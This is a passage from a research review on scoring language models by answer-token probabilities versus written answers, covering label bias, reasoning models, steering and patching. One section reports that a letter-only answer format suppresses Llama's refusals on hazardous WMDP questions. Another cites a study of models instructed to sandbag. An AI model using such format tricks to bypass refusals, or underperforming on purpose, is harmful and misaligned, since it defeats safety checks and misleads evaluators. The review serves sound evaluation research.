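| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 76.4 | 41.2 | 79.7 |

Phi-4 would have opened with a letter on only about one question in nine, but ranking the letters still gave the right answer 76.4% of the time, because small probabilities can be in the right order. Without the supplied opening, Gemma 2 9B often ranked the wrong letter first and scored 33.9%, compared with 72.1% with the opening. The share of valid first tokens therefore can't show whether a ranking is sound, but a low share is a good reason to check the ranking against written answers.

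Instructing the model to answer only with one of the options was less reliable than supplying the opening of its answer. The instruction raised Gemma 2's accuracy to 70.2% but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%. But a supplied opening leaves the model little chance to refuse or to question the options, which matters little in a science test but is a problem in a survey on sensitive subjects.

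This remedy has also helped less on surveys. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) had ten open models imitate respondents to American and German political surveys. It compared eight ways of obtaining an answer across 32 million simulated responses. Each method was judged against the real respondents' answers, so the study tests which method imitates people best and only indirectly which one reflects the model. The first-token methods generally did worst. Making the model write one of the valid options in a fixed format significantly improved the match with individual respondents on three of the four surveys.

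The researchers also presented the options with and without letters, each in the original and reversed order, for a total of four versions. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between the four versions was 0.27 when the researchers read the first token, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.74 with the fixed format, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own reply. Supplying "My answer is" raised the first-token figure only to 0.32. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement between the versions was low with all eight methods, and reading the first token gave the highest, at 0.34.

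*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests and could compare probability scores with generated answers for eight models. The median difference was only 2.8 percentage points, but some gaps were much larger. Gemma 4 had the largest, at 40.9 points, scoring 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by generated answers. Qwen3.6 scored higher by generated answers, with 85.9% compared with 59.2% by probabilities.

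Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports a similar outlier. Three ways of scoring one model on MMLU gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%, but reading the letters at the first position after the chat formatting gave 21.1%, worse than guessing.

The gap has become small for many models but hasn't disappeared. These later studies mostly compare accuracies and don't report how often the two readings disagree on the same question. With a median difference of 2.8 points, the readings could still disagree on many questions, as they did for Mistral with a difference of only 0.4 points.

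Scores based on written answers can also be wrong. In the cybersecurity audit, one test stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6's first line break came during its reasoning, before it had answered, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Verma scored the same Qwen3 8B replies to arithmetic problems using three different rules for finding the final number, and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. When a probability score and a written score disagree, the first step is to read some of the replies.

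### Asking for a letter can suppress a refusal

Stricter instructions make the first token and the written answer agree more often, but they can also change what the model does. In the 2024 study of opinion questions, stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models and generally reduced refusals as well.

Epifantsev and colleagues examined this effect in their study of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer some open questions in at least six of ten attempts each. When the same questions were multiple choice, with an instruction to output only a letter, the most probable first token was nearly always a letter. The model answered these questions correctly about as often as ones it never refused.

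The researchers then looked for the part of the prompt that made Llama answer instead of refusing. They used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. Every version of the prompt kept the four options and ended with "Answer:". With no other text added, the refusal token "I" had a probability of about 0.5. Adding a sentence that announced a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to respond with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

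Moving the instruction from the system prompt, which sets general rules for the conversation, to the user's message made no difference. Three different wordings gave similar results. Qwen3 8B behaved the same way, although only 40 questions were available for its main comparison.

The first token and the written answer would probably agree here, since the whole reply should be one letter. The disagreement is between this prompt and one that asks the question directly. Someone could find that the letter scores match the written letters almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the model does when a user asks the question directly.

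This is a fault in the evaluation. A multiple-choice score on WMDP is evidence of what a model knows, but gives almost no information about whether it would refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside the score.

Their explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect. They propose that the model chooses a letter through a fast process that pre-empts a slower one leading to refusal. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect. But the letter remained far more likely than a refusal, and refusal did not return in Qwen, or in Llama when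 the system prompt required a letter.

A second piece of internal evidence is also clear only in Llama. Llama's internal states on refused questions were about three times closer to a known "refusal direction" when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice. Qwen showed the same pattern, but only weakly and on few questions.

### Two readouts of one experiment

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found an experimental effect whose direction reversed depending on whether it was measured from the first token or the written answer.

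Each model received a question and short profiles of four or six candidates. It picked one candidate and named a fact missing from the profile of another it had rejected. For example, a model might reject a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked the question again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and tried both sentences in the profile of a third candidate that the model hadn't mentioned.

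He checked whether the model's written choice switched to the edited candidate. He also asked the model separately for a single letter and measured the probability of that candidate's letter.

In all six comparisons, both measures showed that supplying the named fact had more effect than supplying the irrelevant sentence. For the effect of location, the two measures pointed in opposite directions in four of six comparisons.

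The clearest conflict involved the irrelevant sentence in the six-candidate version. On 36 items, the model switched its choice when the sentence was in the rejected rival's profile but not when it was in the third candidate's. The reverse happened on only nine items. By the written choices, the sentence had more effect in the rival's profile, and this result was highly significant even after correction for multiple tests. But the probability change was smaller for the rival than for the third candidate by 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.046).

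In the other three conflicting comparisons, the probability difference could have been zero. So only one contradiction is well established, but it is in the comparison where the written choices showed the strongest result.

Rastogi tested three explanations:

- The rival started with a higher probability, 0.14 on average against 0.06, so it might have needed only a small push to win while having less room to rise. Dividing each change by the room available should then have shrunk the conflict. Instead, the difference grew from 0.026 to 0.082.
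- A choice depends on a candidate's lead over its strongest competitor, so the raw probability might be the wrong quantity. But the lead changed in the same direction as the probability.
- A few large drops in probability might have outweighed many small rises. In fact, drops were also more common than rises, by 226 to 181.

None of these explains the conflict, but the measures differ in two other ways. The probability results cover only about 400 of the roughly 550 items with a written choice, mainly because one model's output often lacked some of the letters. The two measures also come from different requests, and the form of the request can affect the probability. An earlier version asked for the letter in a separate message. For one model, moving that request into the existing message changed the probability by a factor of ten or more in over a third of cases.

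In 17.1% of the replies he could verify, Rastogi's first program for reading the written choices returned the candidate that the model had just rejected. If he had not fixed this error, six of the study's twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

### Models that reason before they answer

The single-letter request failed in all 425 cases on one of Rastogi's models, a reasoning model. Such a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, so its first token is always part of the reasoning, not an answer letter.

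One solution is to let the model finish reasoning and read the first token of the answer, as Ahnert and colleagues did. But that token depends on the particular train of thought that came before it. With $r$ as a train of thought and $x$ as the prompt, the probability of answer $k$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, r)$$

A researcher can't add up every possible train of thought, so they have to sample several and average the results. The score then loses its main advantage, which was that it needed only one run of the model.

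Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the train of thought matters. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request they sampled five trains of thought, then five final answers from each. An automatic grader scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1.

If one train of thought always leads to a score of 0 and another always leads to 1, the scores vary a lot across the whole request but not at all once the train of thought is fixed. The researchers found this pattern, to varying degrees, in all four models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation with a fixed train of thought was 0.003. Reading a token score after the reasoning would add almost nothing for that model, since a single written answer already shows the outcome.

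They then looked at requests where the chain of thought strongly affected whether the model refused or complied. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistent refusal and consistent compliance, respectively. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

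Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, seem at first to contradict this. They used a model's internal state at the first token of its train of thought to predict whether it would refuse. They gave several thousand harmful and harmless prompts to four reasoning models, collected one reply to each, and labeled the final answers with four safety classifiers. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict these labels from the internal state. Its AUROC on unseen prompts was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model.

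The first token itself was almost useless. The same kind of classifier, given only that token, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on the harmful and harmless prompts together, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for one given the internal state. For one model the AUROC was exactly 0.50, as it would be if the model's reasoning always began with the same word.

A token score and a probe can both be weighted sums of the same internal numbers. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logit of token $t$ is $w_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final internal state and $w_t$ is a list of weights that the model stores for that token. The two readings are then

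$$\text{token score: } (w_a - w_b)\cdot h \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } v \cdot h + c$$

The researcher chooses the tokens $a$ and $b$, but training has already set their weights to predict the next word. The probe's weights $v$ and constant $c$ are instead fitted to labelled replies to predict refusal, so the probe can use information that has no effect on the next word. But it needs hundreds or thousands of labelled replies, and its success doesn't show that the same information affects whether the model refuses.

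The probe also doesn't show that the reasoning is irrelevant. A model might always refuse 40 of 100 prompts, always answer another 40, and refuse the remaining 20 half the time, depending on its train of thought. A probe that ranked these three groups correctly, but did no better than chance within the borderline group, would have an AUROC of 0.98. So a probe can predict refusals well across prompts even if, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found, the train of thought decides some cases.

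Ri and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning more directly. They cut trains of thought short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers already agreed most of the time, with a disagreement score below 0.2, compared with 0.875 for coin flips. That score is an average over all prompts, including many easy ones, so it doesn't conflict with the gradual changes that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B on selected prompts.

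Switching the reasoning off, as Epifantsev and colleagues did with Qwen3 8B, also gives a usable first token, but the result then describes the model without its reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on changed between 3% and 30% of prompts from mostly refused to mostly answered, or the reverse. Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more with reasoning on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, so no single correction would convert one measurement into the other.

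## Separating a disposition from the words used as labels

A model that answers A may prefer the text beside A, the letter itself, or whatever comes first in the list. A score based on the answer letters can therefore match the model's written answer on every question and still measure only a habit of favoring a certain letter or position. Similarly, a model that tends to answer "No" will seem to reject whatever the question proposes.

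In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) observed models favoring a particular label or position in choices with no right answer. They offered models the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT in changing orders and told them that the labels had no meaning. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times, whichever label it had.

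### Telling the letter from the position

In a standard multiple-choice question, A always comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. Moving the right answer to a different option can show that a model has one of these preferences, but not which one. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answers in MMLU for *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.1% with the answers in their usual places, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% with the usual order, well ahead of Llama, but fell behind it when the right answer was always A, with 65.3%.

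To find the cause, the researchers tried two changes. They shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear in any position, as in B, D, A, C. They also removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text. To measure the bias, they calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, and so on, then took the standard deviation of these rates, which is zero if the model does equally well on every letter. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions.

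| Labels | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters (A to D) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Capital letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9 | 80.3 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7 | 84.9 |
| Numbers (1 to 4) | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
| Small letters (a to d) | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0 | 83.1 |

The model's bias towards particular letters was about as large after shuffling, when a letter no longer indicated a position, and nearly disappeared without letters. The letters were therefore the main cause of the bias in this model. The shuffling test gives clearer evidence of this, because removing the letters also changes the task by making the model write out an option.

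Position mattered more for some of the other 19 models. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced bias after the letters were removed. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC, which could happen if the models' letter and position preferences had been partly cancelling each other.

With two options, X and Y, four layouts are enough to separate the preferences. Let $c$ be the log-odds of X over Y on content alone, $s$ the model's preference for the letter A over B, and $p$ its preference for the first position. If the three simply add up, the log-odds of X are:

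| Layout | Log-odds of X |
|---|---|
| A. X, B. Y | $c + s + p$ |
| A. Y, B. X | $c - s - p$ |
| B. X, A. Y | $c - s + p$ |
| B. Y, A. X | $c + s - p$ |

The average of the first two rows is $c$, so swapping the option texts is enough to recover the content preference. But those rows give only the sum of $s$ and $p$, and the other two layouts are needed to separate them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a study of models instructed to underperform, acknowledges this limit. The options were rotated under fixed letters, so the results could not show whether the models were following a letter or a position.

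In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) varied letter and position separately for several families of models without instruction training. On most questions, the models showed both a letter bias and a position bias, and the preference for the letter A was usually stronger, especially in small models. The researchers suspected that the models favoured A because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced B with I, which is even more common at the start of a sentence, the small models favoured I instead. They then tried letters of similar frequency, starting with R, S and N. The letter bias became somewhat less common, but the position bias grew substantially.

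### Cancelling the habit

Suppose a model would choose option X over Y with a probability of 0.60 based on content alone, and the letter A over B with a probability of 0.70 regardless of content. The odds are 1.5 for X and 2.33 for A. If the two preferences act independently, their odds multiply. When X is labelled A, the odds of X are 3.5, a probability of 0.78. When X is labelled B, they are 1.5 / 2.33, or 0.64, a probability of 0.39, so the model appears to prefer X in one order and Y in the other.

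The log-odds of X are +1.25 in the first order and −0.44 in the second. Their average is 0.41, and the unrounded average converts back to a probability of exactly 0.60. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.58.

That error is small, but it grows as the model's preference for one label gets stronger. If the model favours X with probability 0.90 on content alone and favours the label A with probability 0.99, it chooses X with probability 0.999 when X is labelled A and 0.083 when X is labelled B. The average of these probabilities is 0.54, while averaging the log-odds still recovers 0.90. The 0.54 figure correctly describes how often the model would choose X if someone shuffled the options before each request, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers X on content.

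Averaging over every order is expensive, since four options have 24 orders. Rotating the options so that each appears once beside each letter takes four runs per question. PriDe, the correction that Wang and colleagues tried, comes from Zheng and colleagues and is cheaper because it estimates the habit from only a few questions. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter $d_i$ is proportional to a prior for that letter times the model's belief in the option $o$ beside it:

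$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\,P_{\text{content}}(o)$$

Over a full set of rotations, every letter appears beside every option once. The content therefore contributes the same amount to each letter's average log-probability, and the differences between these averages reflect only the prior:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I)\right)$$

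Here $I$ is a rotation and $n$ is the number of rotations. The corrected score for an option is the observed probability of its letter divided by that letter's prior, rescaled so that the scores for all options add up to one.

In the example, A has a probability of 0.78 in one order and 0.61 in the other. Averaging each label's log probabilities across the two orders, then normalizing, gives priors of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing the first order's probabilities by these priors gives 0.78 / 0.70 = 1.11 for X and 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.74 for Y, so X's share of the total is 0.60.

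On a four-option test, estimating the prior from 5% of the questions and applying the average to the rest takes 15% more runs than scoring each question once, compared with 300% more for rotating every question. PriDe doesn't require the correct answers. Priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

PriDe assumes that the habit is much the same for every question and doesn't depend on the order of the options. Because the letters stay in alphabetical order, the prior combines letter and position preferences, so the correction can remove both without showing which one caused the bias. It also can't correct a letter score that differs from the written answer for other reasons, which may be why written answers were still less biased in two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

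### Whose opinions a model shares

Order effects have undermined some claims about which people a model's opinions resemble. Santurkar and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to answer letters with the survey answers of American demographic groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this method on 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

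With the answers in their usual order, the models seemed to differ a lot, and larger models spread their probability more evenly. Averaging over different orders removed most of these differences. Models without instruction training then gave almost uniform answers regardless of size, even to questions that people answer very unevenly, such as whether a person has given birth in the past year.

A model with nearly uniform answers will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another 90 to 10, a coin flip is closer to the first group, although it has no opinion. Santurkar and colleagues found that models without instruction training were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models represented people who were widowed or aged 65 or over poorly. In the same surveys,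 the groups most aligned with the models had the most even answers in their demographic categories, and the two poorly represented groups had the least even answers in theirs.

This pattern held both before and after the correction, which mainly affected comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think order and label effects could also explain a reported shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after training on human feedback.

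Some of the uniformity may come from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. In the example with a content preference of 0.90 and a letter habit of 0.99, the averaged answer has an entropy of 0.995, almost the maximum of 1, although the entropy of the content preference is only 0.47. Averaging could therefore hide real preferences in small models, which had the strongest bias towards A. It is less likely to explain the uniformity in larger models, whose answers were often close to uniform even before averaging.

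Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, gave only 6 of its 25 answers nearer to the census than to an even split.

Later studies also found large order effects. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the answers had a much larger effect than adding typos. On the study's scale, reordering had an effect of 24.9 for Llama 2 7B and 45.8 for Llama 2 13B, compared with at most 2.3 and 11.7 for typos. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale moved a small model's mean answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore reversed the scale for half of their samples.

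Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of these changes was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. A claim that a model's answers resemble one country's more than another's could therefore depend on the questionnaire's layout.

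The options offered to the model can also affect the result. Khan and colleagues report that some published findings about models' preferences between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, did not replicate when the model could say it was indifferent.

### Steady totals, changed answers

Some overall results change little when the answers are reordered. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI alters the messages people send through it, reports a main rate of 0.570 with the answers in the usual order and 0.584 with the order reversed.

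An overall rate can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change, as happened on ChartQA. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one of the three options is "unknown". The researchers scored every question with the options in all three rotations. Using a single fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order of the options changed.

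Satla and Nagaraj found the same kind of cancellation in GPT-4o. Its score on 50 reasoning questions was 39 both before and after they changed the labels, but 11 answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so the new labels probably did not cause all 11 changes.

Exact repeats served as a baseline for 41 model versions. In one group of 18, new labels changed 6.7 more answers per 100 than an exact repeat did, and a new order changed 8.2 more. In another group of 13, the differences were only 0.7 and 0.6. The groups differed in both models and sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't show why these changes had so much less effect in the second group.

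Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models by moving the right answer from A to D. They scored the letter the model wrote. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy on MMLU across those positions. "Examples" means the prompt included five solved questions.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
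|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The researchers conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is uneven. Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than Qwen3 8B when answering directly, the setting closest to a first-token score. Reasoning step by step reduced the gap for most models, but it did not always help in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 had less position bias in its extended reasoning mode. Each letter always appeared in the same position, so these results can't separate a bias toward a letter from a bias toward a position.

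### A steering vector built from a label

Labels can also get into steering vectors. If all the examples in one group lead to the same label, the difference between the groups' average states will include whatever makes the model write that label. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the output weights of two label tokens. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ just before the output changes their logit difference by about

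$$\alpha\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot v$$

This change is the same for every input, so it can improve a test score without improving the model's reasoning.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The model answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions in the test wrong. They subtracted the model's average state on failures from its average state on successes and added the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16. When they applied this vector only to contradictions, the model got all of them right.

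The vector could have repaired the model's reasoning or changed only the label it gave. Results on contradictions couldn't distinguish the two, because "contradiction" was always the right answer. The researchers therefore applied the vector to a sample of 500 questions where "entailment" was the right answer. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and in all 298 errors the model answered "contradiction".

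The most informative control varied when the vector was added. Adding it only at the final label token had the full effect, while adding it only during the written reasoning had none. Another control added a constant to the label's logit instead of changing the internal states. This matched the vector's accuracy on the original task and on three other reasoning tests, as expected if both interventions force the same label. Moving the vector to layer 2 raised accuracy by only 15.4 points and caused 3,465 unwanted changes elsewhere. Llama's vector also raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6% after a learned conversion between the two models' internal states, while a random conversion had no such effect.

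One control, a vector built after shuffling the success and failure labels, also scored 100%, and this result is harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos say the vector still pointed along the label direction, but a thorough shuffle should have mixed both labels into both groups. The test contained only contradictions, so any vector that flipped the answer would have scored 100%.

The evidence on steering strength is also inconsistent. According to the text, no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But the paper's table shows 100% accuracy on the original task at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. Even if the table is right, a constant shift towards one label could explain the perfect accuracy. Suppose "entailment" leads by 5 logits on true entailments and by 2 on contradictions. Subtracting 3 from both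 leads makes every answer right, although the model distinguishes the two kinds of question no better than before.

When pilot tests changed the label words to A and B, or to Yes and No, the model still missed every contradiction, and the vectors still aligned with the label logits.

### One direction, three sets of labels

Reversing what the labels mean tests a steering vector more directly. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. Using prompts that called for Yes or No, the paper subtracted the average state for incorrect answers from the average state for correct ones. It then added this direction three quarters of the way through the model, under three sets of labels.

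| Labels for correct and incorrect | Change in logit difference per unit of dose | Model and dataset pairs with a positive effect | Rise in "correct" verdicts, dose −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and No | 2.39 | 14 of 14 | 9.3 points |
| A and B | 1.30 | 14 of 14 | 4.3 points |
| B and A | 0.46 | 13 of 14 | 2.7 points |

The logit difference is the logit of the label that means "correct" minus the logit of the other label. One unit of dose is one standard deviation of the model's states along the direction. Random directions, and directions built from shuffled data, changed the difference by 0.005 or less.

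The A/B and B/A rows should match if the vector affected only the judgement, and have opposite signs if it only favoured the letter A. If the two effects add up, the judgement accounts for (1.30 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.88 logits and the preference for A accounts for (1.30 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.42, about a third of the A/B effect.

How much of the effect comes from the judgement and how much from the letter depends on the layer. Halfway through the model, the A/B and B/A effects were 0.61 and 0.49, which gives 0.55 for the judgement and only 0.06 for the letter. Nine tenths of the way through, the B/A effect was −0.16, so a vector meant to make the model say "correct" shifted it slightly towards the label for "incorrect".

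Jang and colleagues also used this kind of direction as a probe, reading the judgement from the final layer. The probe built with Yes and No had an AUROC of 0.815 with those labels, 0.798 with A/B and 0.792 with B/A. The AUROC fell to 0.640 when "No" meant correct, and to 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. Replacing Yes and No with letters lowered the AUROC much less than reversing what Yes and No meant.

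To correct for this, they ran the same inputs under different instructions and subtracted one internal state from another. Since the input was the same, the differences reflected the instruction. They collected the main directions of these differences, typically eight, as the columns of a matrix $E$, and removed them from the probe's direction $w$:

$$w' = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Finding $E$ doesn't require knowing the correct answers, although building the original probe does. The corrected probe reached 0.781 when "No" meant correct and 0.802 for the negated question, even though neither condition was used to find $E$. Probes trained separately on each condition reached 0.805.

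The researchers then built a probe from the models' own Yes/No verdicts. The corrected probe still predicted a model's original verdict, with an AUROC of 0.953, on inputs where negating the question reversed the model's judgement. This is good evidence that the original judgement was still readable. But the steering experiment used the uncorrected direction, so it doesn't show whether removing $E$ would make the effects more equal across the three sets of labels. The study also covers only two-way judgements, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

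### When the ranking held in written answers

Scores based on answer letters can still lead to the right conclusion about which steering method works best. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared four ways of building a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. For seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking, they measured the probability the model gave to the answer letter that matched the behaviour. They also had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

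Subtracting one group's average state from the other's was the best method for all seven behaviours when measured by letter probability. In the open-ended answers, it was best for four behaviours and second for the other three, behind a method that trains a classifier. The ranking of the methods therefore largely held across the two tests. But the vectors for the open-ended test came from examples without letters, so the results don't show that a vector built from examples with letters works equally well on written answers.

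The size of the effects was much less consistent. For refusal, the probability of the matching letter was 23% when the average-difference vector was subtracted and 88% when it was added, but the open-ended rating differed by only 0.4 points. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the average-difference vector changed the letter probability by 61 percentage points and the classifier's vector changed it by 42. In open-ended answers, the classifier's vector had the larger effect, changing the rating by 7.58 points compared with 2.28 for the average-difference vector. Im and Li tuned the strength of each vector for the letter test but used a fixed strength for the open-ended test, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

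### Guards against label effects

The most useful guard against label preference is to swap the labels for every item. For a two-option score, researchers can run both orders and average the log-odds. It also helps to report how many answers change after the swap, compared with how many change when the exact prompt is repeated. A steering vector needs the swap both when it is built and when it is tested. Researchers can build it from examples in which each label stands for each answer half the time, so that a constant label preference cancels. They can then test it with the labels reversed at the layer where they add the vector, since the result at one layer may not hold at another.

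Using several pairs of labels shows whether the size of an effect is reliable. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the effects for different pairs had the same sign at three quarters of the model's depth but differed fivefold in size. A researcher who had tried only Yes and No would have overestimated how well the vector worked with other labels.

Neutral symbols are less effective at preventing label preferences. In Satla and Nagaraj's experiments, 199 of 363 tests with arbitrary identifiers (55%) still showed uneven choices, compared with 299 of 381 with familiar words (78%). *ABCD* (2026) proposes giving every option the same label, having the model write out its choice in full, and matching that text to the closest option. This removes any preference between labels but is slower than scoring a single token.

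Written answers are the best check on whether an effect extends beyond the labels. For steering, the test should include questions where the label the vector favours is wrong, as in Yuan and Vlachos's entailment test. The order of the options still needs to vary, because written answers can also show order effects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in open form, and the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no.

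## Token sets as readouts of a model's internal layers

Researchers usually use the same logit difference that a steering vector raises or lowers to find which part of a model produces a behaviour. They disable or patch a component and judge its contribution by how much the logit difference changes. Measuring the difference between other tokens can change which component ranks highest, even in the same model.

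### Each pair of words is a direction

A model's final internal state $h$ is a sum. Each attention head adds a vector to it, and so does each MLP, a block that processes every position separately. Let $v_i$ be the vector that component $i$ adds, with the starting vector for the input token counted as one of the components. The model rescales the total before computing logits. If that rescaling is held fixed, the logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$ splits into one share per component:

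$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h = \sum_i (w_a - w_b)\cdot v_i$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the tokens' output weights. A component's share depends on what it writes and on the direction $w_a - w_b$, which the researcher sets by choosing the tokens.

In a hypothetical model, each state consists of only two numbers. One part of the model writes (2, 0) and another writes (1, 3). "Happy" minus "sad" gives the direction (1, 0), and "thrilled" minus "gloomy" gives (1, 1).

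| Part writes | "Happy" minus "sad" | "Thrilled" minus "gloomy" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |

The first part matters most for one pair of words, and the second part matters most for the other. Both results are correct, but neither shows which part handles good feeling in general. Venkatesh's claim about the layers that process good and bad news could also depend on the words chosen to measure them.

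When each side has several words, the direction also depends on how the score combines them. A mean of logits averages the words' output weights equally, while a sum of probabilities weights each word by its share of the set's probability. In the hypothetical chatbot from the first section, "I" had a probability of 0.40, "As" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.05, so under a sum of probabilities "I" gets 73% of the weight on the refusal side. These shares, and therefore the direction, change across prompts and layers.

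The formula covers only a component's direct effect on the output. An early head can also change what later layers write, and the rescaling depends on the whole state, so a component with a share of zero may still affect the output considerably.

### Why patching studies use logit differences

Early patching studies used various scores, including plain probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that the choice of score could change which components looked important. It recommended the logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

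Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.001 before patching. A component that raises the answer's log-odds by 2 increases the probability by 0.0063, to 0.0073. A component that lowers the log-odds by 2 reduces the probability by only 0.0009, because it was already close to zero. The two effects are the same size on a log-odds scale.

They also recommended creating the comparison by swapping words in the prompt rather than adding random noise to the model's internal states, because noise can produce states that never occur with ordinary text.

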